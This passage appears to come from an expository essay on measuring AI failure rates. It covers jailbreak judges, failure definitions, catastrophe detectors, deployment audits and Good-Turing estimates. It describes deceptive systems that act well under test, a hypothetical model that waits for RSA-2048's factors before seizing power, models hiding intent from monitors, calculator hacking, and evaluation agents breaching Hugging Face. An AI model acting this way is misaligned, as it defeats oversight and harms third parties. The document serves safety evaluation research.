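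*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked the StrongREJECT judge against human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and kept only the responses that the judge flagged as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these and considered 1,437 of them harmful, or 22 percent. The percentage depends on the mix of attacks and models, but it is low enough to change conclusions about which attack works best. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack, which tries up to 10,000 variations of each request, had the highest measured success rate. After the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people considered harmful, Best-of-N had the lowest.

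Further optimising the attacks didn't consistently lead people to rate the responses as more harmful either. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks that add meaningless strings may confuse the model into making things up. Some judges mistake these answers for successful jailbreaks, which can raise an attack's measured success rate without causing more harm.

Using several judges is not a dependable solution. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four other judges on a balanced set of the labelled responses, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. The test was unusually hard because every response had already triggered StrongREJECT, and the judges would probably do better on ordinary responses. But on some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. A system such as *AdversaBench*, which records a failure immediately if all its judges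 agree, could therefore accept false alarms.

The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each kind of request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged response has an independent 22 percent chance of being a real failure, ten of them will include at least one real failure about 91 percent of the time. But flagged responses to the same request often share a cause, so the true figure may be lower.

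Missed failures are harder for a search to overcome. If a rule misses a paracetamol overdose because the answer gives the dose in tablets instead of grams, the answer gets a low score and the search moves on. An estimate based on the same rule doesn't count it either. Nobody would correct either mistake, because people normally read only the responses the detector flags.

### The failure rate depends on the definition

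A detector's errors are often hard to distinguish from disagreements about the definition. Dobi and colleagues report that most of the language model's false alarms at Pinterest are close to what the policy forbids, and few are harmless. A slightly stricter policy would turn many of them into correct detections.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail or its malicious code would not run. A tester who counted only responses that would work would find a lower rate of harmful responses in the same data. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming studies seldom spell out their criteria for success, and that without such criteria it makes no sense to ask how accurate a judge is.

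Changing the threshold for a failure can change the failure rate severalfold. In the toxic-story test by Liu and colleagues, lowering the minimum score from 5 to 3 raised the rate more than sixfold. The model and the stories were the same, so a developer who quotes one of these rates also has to give the threshold.

A change of definition can also make existing samples useless, as it did for the importance sampler in that test, and a better proposal can make this problem worse. Liu and colleagues point out that the ideal proposal for a score of at least 5 never produces a story that scores between 3 and 5. Those milder stories make up about 85 percent of the failure probability at the lower threshold, so the ideal proposal would miss that share, while the imperfect sampler in the experiment missed 58 percent.

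Weighted ensemble avoids this problem, and its samples remain unbiased for any new definition of failure. The tester has to keep the full text of the stories to run a new detector on them.

Unbiased samples can still give estimates that are too imprecise to use. Suppose a program copied toxic-looking drafts to produce more toxic stories, and the developer reuses its samples to estimate how often the model gives false medical advice. Copying those drafts did not make false medical advice more common, so the samples may contain no example of it, and the estimate will be zero in most tests.

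### Estimating how often a catastrophe detector fires

All the searches and most of the estimates so far need examples of the failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. It imagines an engineering assistant M, which reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A catastrophe detector C returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 if not. For a distribution D of project descriptions, the goal is to estimate

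$$P_{x \sim D}\big(C(M(x)) = 1\big)$$

The definition of a catastrophe is deliberately narrow and covers only behaviour that must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth would count, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would not.

A developer with such a detector could run it on every action and block the ones it flags. The Alignment Research Center assumes that running it that often would take too many resources. It adds that blocking an action could be catastrophic in an emergency with no safe alternative.

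If C is also a neural network, the tester can treat C and M as one larger network and study how it produces a 1. For example, C might flag an action only when 20 internal quantities are all too large, and each might be too large one time in 100. If the quantities are independent, the probability of an alarm is (1/100)<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−40</sup>, which the tester can calculate without seeing an alarm. Wu and Hilton's activation method is an early attempt at this kind of estimate, but it did worse than importance sampling in their experiments.

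The Alignment Research Center wants such a method partly because a deceptive system might behave well whenever it suspects a test. It would probably mistake a test for real use occasionally and act catastrophically, but perhaps too rarely for a red team to see it. A harmless system would almost never suggest a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complex. Even a rough estimate of how likely each system is to act catastrophically could therefore distinguish the two.

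A system might also wait for a signal that it can recognise but that a red team can't produce, however long it searches. *Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former researcher at the center, gives an example it credits to Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody is known to have found. A system could behave well until it reads the correct factors, which it can check by multiplying them, and then try to seize power.

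The essay uses this example to object to the proposal. Any distribution that testers construct beforehand gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the probability of failure would be astronomically small, and training against it would be unlikely to change the system's plan. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its methods would miss such cases. It hopes that a later method can include whatever the system knows about the inputs it will receive, but the essay's author knows of no proposed way to do this.

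The essay also expresses doubt that the method can give realistic probabilities for ordinary misbehaviour. Suppose a system fails only on messages that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 messages. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 of a trillion messages. If they always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times as high. The probability depends on how people write, which the tester can't learn by studying the network alone. According to the essay, the center holds that the estimate only has to reflect what the system has learned about connections between such properties.

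The Alignment Research Center admits that the proposal also needs a detector that nobody yet knows how to build. The starting point is a weaker, trusted model that examines the stronger system's actions. It would get more time, and it could question the stronger system, run experiments and flag anything it didn't understand. It might still miss a catastrophic action that the stronger system suggests, or mistake a harmless one for a catastrophe.

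The Alignment Research Center argues that a detector may be good enough even if it has only a small chance of catching each catastrophe. Suppose a deceptive system attempts a catastrophe on one test input in a million, and the detector recognises one attempt in 1,000. The probability of an alarm on any given input is then one in a billion. That is too rare to show up in any practical test, but an accurate estimate of the probability could reveal it. If a harmless system sets off an alarm on only one input in a trillion, the deceptive system is about 1,000 times more likely to set one off.

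This reply lowers the required sensitivity, but false alarms must still be extremely rare. If harmless actions trigger a false alarm once in 10 million inputs, the deceptive system sets off only about 1 percent more alarms than the harmless one. The Alignment Research Center recognises this limit. It hopes to improve the detector by distinguishing actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that the system chose because they look harmless.

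The detector has to be even more robust if developers train the system to lower the estimate. Training may remove the dangerous behaviour, or it may favour dangerous actions that the detector misses. *Low Probability Estimation* raises a similar concern about the estimate itself, which training could lower without making the system safer. If the detector has no chance of recognising some kind of catastrophe, a deceptive system with this information could cause such a catastrophe and still get the same estimate as a harmless system.

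## Failures nobody thought to define

A test can miss a danger because nobody included it in the failure event, E, even if the system deceives no one. Suppose a developer tests the assistant for only one failure: telling an adult to take more than 4 grams of paracetamol in a day. The search covers every possible input and finds nothing, so the developer correctly estimates the failure probability as zero. The assistant may still tell people with liver disease that 4 grams a day is safe for them, although many should take less. That answer is outside E because it doesn't recommend more than 4 grams. If the assistant gives it once in a million requests and answers a billion requests a day, a thousand people receive it every day.

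To put this generally, let D be the set of all dangerous outcomes, whether or not anyone has thought of them. Then

$$P(D) = P(D \cap E) + P(D \setminus E)$$

The first term is the probability of dangerous outcomes in E, the set of outcomes the test counts as failures, and the second is the probability of dangerous outcomes outside E. A search looks for an outcome in E, and an estimate approximates P(E). If the system starts giving dangerous answers outside E where it used to give harmless ones, neither result changes. So even with a perfect search and an exact estimate, the second term could be anything from 0 to 1 − P(E).

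A test of E can't confirm that a model's caution extends beyond E. If a model never recommends an overdose, it is often reasonable to guess that it has learned to be careful with medicines and will be careful about liver disease too, but this is a belief about how the model generalises. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the measured rate of compliance with requests about violent crime fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses, while the rate for hate rose from 11.4 to 38.0. Neither figure indicated that GPT-5.1 had also begun calculator hacking, the disguised use of the web browser as a calculator. OpenAI reports that calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in its study of these models.

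### Unnamed, invisible or out of reach

Nobody had named calculator hacking as a danger. Anyone could have read the responses, and a grader with the right instructions could have flagged them, but nobody had written those instructions. The usual methods work once someone describes the behaviour.

In other cases, the tester has named the danger but the test has no way to detect it. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, discusses this problem for fuzzing, in which one program (the fuzzer) feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another and watches for errors. A fuzzer may trigger a privilege escalation, which gives a user rights they shouldn't have, and miss it because detecting it requires a check made for that kind of flaw. Graders of language models have a similar weakness. They often detect deception by reading the model's written reasoning, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before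 Release by Simulating Deployment* warns that future models may reason less legibly, skip key steps or learn to hide their intent. A lie could then look just like an honest mistake. Adding "lies" to the failure event wouldn't help, and the developer would need other evidence, such as a log of what the model's tools returned.

A test can also miss a danger because it never triggers it. Böhme gives the example of a phone app with a flaw that only a system event, such as a low battery, can expose. A fuzzer that can't generate system events will never find the flaw, even with a perfect detector. Replayed conversations have the same limit when a new model comes with a new tool, because nobody asked the old model to use it. The OpenAI researchers acknowledge that even weighted sampling would not be enough if old conversations don't bring out the dangers of a model's new abilities.

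Running ten times as many cases solves none of these problems. The developer has to describe the danger, improve the detector or change the test environment, depending on which is at fault.

A test's score may reveal little about events outside its definition, as a case from July 2026 shows. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation that scored whether agents could exploit flaws in software. During the evaluation, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which did not improve their scores. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI traced it to its agents only after a separate security alert on 19 July. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet, so it had foreseen the general danger, but the score did not measure it.

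### Counting everything unusual as a failure

One remedy is to define E broadly enough to cover everything dangerous. For an agent, E could include any action outside the assigned task. This definition would cover an agent that was supposed only to correct a spreadsheet but posted the customer list on a public website, even if nobody had thought about customer lists. It would also cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

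Flagging every action that nobody asked for produces many harmless alarms, because agents often do small things unprompted, such as installing a missing software package or opening a neighbouring file. Suppose this happens in one run out of 50, and one run in a million contains a dangerous action. A million runs then produce about 20,000 alarms, of which about one matters. At two minutes per alarm, reading them all would take a person about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work.

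The measured failure rate also becomes nearly meaningless. Here it is 2 percent, and almost all of those failures are harmless. If the next version of the agent takes half as many harmless actions that nobody requested but is 100 times as likely to do something dangerous, the rate falls to about 1 percent, and the new version looks safer. A search for failures will find an unrequested package installation after about 50 runs and stop. If the search learns from its successes, it will get better at provoking package installations.

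A broad definition also moves the decision about what is dangerous from before the test to after it, when reviewers have to judge every alarm. Two reviewers may disagree about whether reading a colleague's file to find the right date format is part of the task, and without a written rule neither is wrong. These judgements can be difficult even when the alarm is about something serious. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not have to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

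Another broad definition would count any unusual internal state of the model as a failure. This might catch a danger that leaves no trace in the text. The tester records the model's activations on ordinary requests and sets a threshold that, say, only one response in 1,000 exceeds. Measuring the alarm rate on ordinary requests then adds no information, because the tester chose that rate. At a billion requests a day, there would be a million alarms, many of them probably caused by rare languages or odd topics. The definition could also miss real dangers, since an assistant that has learned the wrong dose for a drug may be in an ordinary internal state when it gives that dose.

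A more workable compromise is to define failures by their consequences. E might contain any permanent deletion of data and any transfer of data outside the company, however the agent causes it. If only one in 100,000 harmless runs meets this definition, a million runs produce about ten false alarms instead of 20,000. But someone still has to list the consequences that count, and this list leaves out other dangers, such as an agent persuading an employee to approve a fraudulent payment.

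### Looking for dangers before the test

Engineers draw up such lists through hazard analysis. They start from the harm they want to prevent, go through what the system does step by step, and ask how each step could go wrong. Chemical engineers developed one well-known version, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for their plants in the 1960s. Its fixed set of guide words prompts people to consider deviations they might otherwise overlook. The table applies some of these words to one step, in which the assistant states the maximum daily dose of paracetamol.

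| Guide word | Possible deviation | In the original failure event? |
|---|---|---|
| No | It gives no maximum to a user who needs one | No |
| More | It gives a maximum above 4 grams | Yes |
| Part of | It gives the maximum for a single dose but not for a day | No |
| As well as | It gives the right maximum but adds that paracetamol in cold remedies doesn't count | Arguable |
| Other than | It gives the paracetamol limit for a different medicine | No |

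Five minutes of this turns up at least three dangers that the original test would have missed. It doesn't turn up the advice about liver disease, which the analysts would find only if they also considered who is asking. Applying "other than" to the step "the model searches the web" might even have suggested that a model could use its browser for something else. That is easy to see in hindsight, but a full analysis would produce hundreds of such deviations, most of which would never occur, and nobody could know beforehand which to take seriously.

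The international car safety standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, explicitly deals with dangers that developers' analysis has missed. It applies when a car is dangerous even though none of its parts has failed, for example because its camera doesn't recognise a pedestrian in an unusual posture. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where drivers can use the function. They look for unknown ones with methods such as long road tests and randomly varied simulations, and they keep monitoring the cars after release. Once they discover a hazardous scenario, they can fix the problem and test for it. The standard does not require developers to find every hazardous scenario, but they must show that the remaining risk is acceptably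 low.

Road tests can estimate that risk, even for scenarios nobody has imagined, because the harm is well defined. Collisions are in E from the start, and the test driver will notice one whatever causes it. If a car drives 3 million kilometres on representative roads without a collision, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one collision per million kilometres, including collisions from causes nobody has named.

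A chat assistant's failures rarely produce such a clear signal. If a user with liver disease follows its advice and falls ill a week later, the conversation looks no different from one that ended well. The developer can't count illnesses, so it has to count dangerous answers, and must first know what makes an answer dangerous.

### Reading responses without a list of failures

Testers can also read a model's responses without deciding in advance what to look for. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, a new model answers messages from past conversations, and an automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour before graders count the known kinds. If the audit finds one that matters, the researchers add it to their list and write instructions for a grader. They finalise the definitions and estimate the rates only after this step. After the release, they also audit real conversations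 to check whether the list left out anything important.

The researchers ran the audit retrospectively for GPT-5.1 and found that it would have discovered calculator hacking before the release. The old conversations didn't need to contain the behaviour, because the new model produced it when answering the old questions. But this is only one success, and it involved a fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. They describe it as limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

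Researchers registered a falsifiable prediction for GPT-5.4 that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT conversations at a rate of about 0.003 percent or higher. Their audit of about 700,000 real conversations from March 2026, after the model's release, found no new kind, which is consistent with the prediction.

The threshold depends on two assumptions: that the audit notices any new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds. The researchers allowed a 5 percent chance of missing any of them, or 0.5 percent for each. The threshold θ is therefore the rate at which

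$$P\big(\text{fewer than 10 cases in 700,000}\big) = \frac{0.05}{10} = 0.005$$

This gives θ = 0.00286 percent. A kind of misbehaviour with that rate should appear 20 times in a sample on average, and fewer than ten times in only one sample out of 200. Repeating the calculation with other assumptions shows which assumption affects the result more.

| Cases the audit needs to notice a new kind | Largest number of new kinds | Threshold |
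|---|---|---|
| 10 (as registered) | 10 | 0.0029 percent |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0034 percent |
| 50 | 10 | 0.010 percent |

The threshold hardly changes if we allow ten times as many new kinds of failure, but it more than triples if the audit needs 50 cases instead of ten. If the audit can't recognise a behaviour, there is no threshold for it, however many conversations the researchers read. Calculator hacking is their only direct evidence of what the audit can recognise in practice.

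Even if both assumptions hold, a new kind of misbehaviour with a rate just below the threshold could occur about 28,000 times a day in an assistant that answers a billion requests a day. The audit also looked only for misaligned behaviour. A model that gives wrong advice about liver disease by mistake might not count as misaligned, so the audit could miss it.

An audit before release has less evidence. In a replay of 200,000 conversations, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.01 percent, but only if the replay produces the behaviour as often as real use does. For GPT-5.4, the replay produced calculator hacking 21 times less often than real use did. If the replay suppressed an unknown behaviour to the same degree, and that behaviour occurred 35 times per 100,000 responses in real use, it would appear only about three times in the 200,000 simulated responses instead of 70. The researchers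 couldn't have measured this gap for a behaviour that nobody was tracking.

An open-ended audit therefore helps most with dangers that are fairly common and easy to recognise once someone reads the response. It can't find a danger that leaves no trace in the response or the model's reasoning, or one that the replayed conversations never trigger. OpenAI says large-scale auditing will not catch every new failure.

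### Estimating how much remains unseen

Software testers have long had to decide when they have tested enough. Böhme describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification rules did not specify how long the fuzzer had to run or how much remaining risk was acceptable. Individual security researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

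Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, proposes to borrow a method from ecology. Ecologists who collect insects in a rainforest know that they have not seen every species, and they estimate what is missing from the species they have seen only once. For a tester, each sample is an input and each species is a kind of behaviour, such as a kind of failure. If f<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in n samples, the estimated chance that the next sample shows a new kind is

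$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next response shows a new kind of failure is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of responses read. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 responses, sort the failures into kinds and find that six kinds appear only once. The estimated chance is then 6 in 10,000. If the responses are a random sample of real use, an assistant that answers a billion requests a day would produce about 600,000 failures a day of kinds the reviewers had not seen.

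To see why this works, imagine shuffling the 10,000 responses and reading them in a new order. The last response reveals a new kind of failure only if it is one of the six whose kind appears nowhere else, and the chance of that is 6 in 10,000. The algebra gives the same answer. If kind i appears in a sample with probability p<sub>i</sub>, the chance that n samples miss it and the next one shows it is p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in n samples, divided by n, is

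$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is the chance that the nth sample shows a new kind. With thousands of samples, this is practically the same as the chance that the next sample will show one. The tester doesn't need to know how many kinds there are or how common each one is. The estimate is still rough when f<sub>1</sub> is small, since f<sub>1</sub> could easily be four or eight instead of six in a second set of 10,000 responses.

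Böhme demonstrated the method by running the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, software that many browsers use to read images. Böhme defined each kind of behaviour by the path taken through the program's code and whether the program crashed.

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen exactly once | Estimated chance that the next input shows a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7.0 in a million |
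| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

Between 12 and 24 hours, the fuzzer tried about 61 million inputs and found about 150 new paths, or roughly 2.5 per million inputs. This rate is below the estimate made at 12 hours and above the one made at 24 hours, as it should be if new paths are becoming steadily harder to find.

Estimating how many paths remained was harder. The 12-hour figures give an estimated total of about 6,400 paths and the 24-hour figures about 5,200, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week. The chance of finding a new path depends mainly on the more common unseen paths, while the total also includes paths so rare that the sample contains almost no information about them.

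The program never crashed. Because a first crash would be a new kind of behaviour, Böhme treats the Good-Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one. For a failure that the tester can already detect, however, the rule of three gives a much lower bound if the inputs are independent. After 63.6 million inputs without a crash, that bound is about 0.05 in a million, roughly 150 times lower than the Good-Turing estimate. Unlike the rule of three, the Good-Turing estimate indicates how much of the program's behaviour nobody has seen yet, including behaviour that might be dangerous in ways other than a crash.

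### What can make the unseen share look too small

The reviewers have to recognise a new kind of failure for it to count. If they read several faulty answers about liver disease and notice nothing wrong, those answers don't count towards f<sub>1</sub>, and the estimate can be zero even though the failure is common. Böhme says that such statistical guarantees apply only to flaws the detector can recognise and the fuzzer can produce.

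The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers sort the failures. Suppose the six kinds that appeared once are all invented references, each on a different subject. If a reviewer counts them as one kind, that kind has six examples and no kind has exactly one, so the estimate falls from 0.0006 to zero although the responses are the same. Reviewers should agree on how to sort failures before they start, which is difficult when the aim is to find kinds that nobody expects.

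An adaptive search biases the Good-Turing estimate because each input depends on the results of earlier ones. The red team that found 500 failures, all on odd inputs, would have 500 examples of one kind of failure and no kind seen only once. Its estimate would be zero, even though ordinary-looking requests cause 10,000 failures a day.

AFL is adaptive too, but Böhme found that the estimates still became more accurate as the fuzzer tried more inputs. His tests covered six programs and took 8.2 months of computing time. However, adaptation can cause sudden jumps. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo test, the fuzzer had executed 70.5 percent of the program's statements. An extrapolation from the same family of methods predicted 71.7 percent after 15 minutes, but the true figure was 83.3 percent. Even a perfectly accurate estimate would describe only the inputs this fuzzer generates. Böhme interprets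 the estimate as the chance that an attacker with a similar fuzzer and no more resources finds something the tester missed. This is useful for security but is not a failure rate in ordinary use.

The estimate also does not reflect how serious the unseen failures are. Finding six new kinds of clumsy wording in 10,000 samples gives the same estimate, 0.0006, as finding six new kinds of dangerous medical advice. A catastrophic failure with a probability of one in a billion adds almost nothing to the estimate, because a sample of that size would almost never contain it.

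Böhme considers a more basic objection, that anyone can write a small program with a branch that almost no input reaches, and no sample of ordinary runs would reveal it. He replies that typical programs aren't like this, and his tests support him for ordinary software. But a system that behaves well until it reads the prime factors of RSA-2048 would have exactly this kind of branch. If its ordinary responses contained no rare kinds of failure, the Good-Turing estimate would be zero no matter how many responses a tester read.
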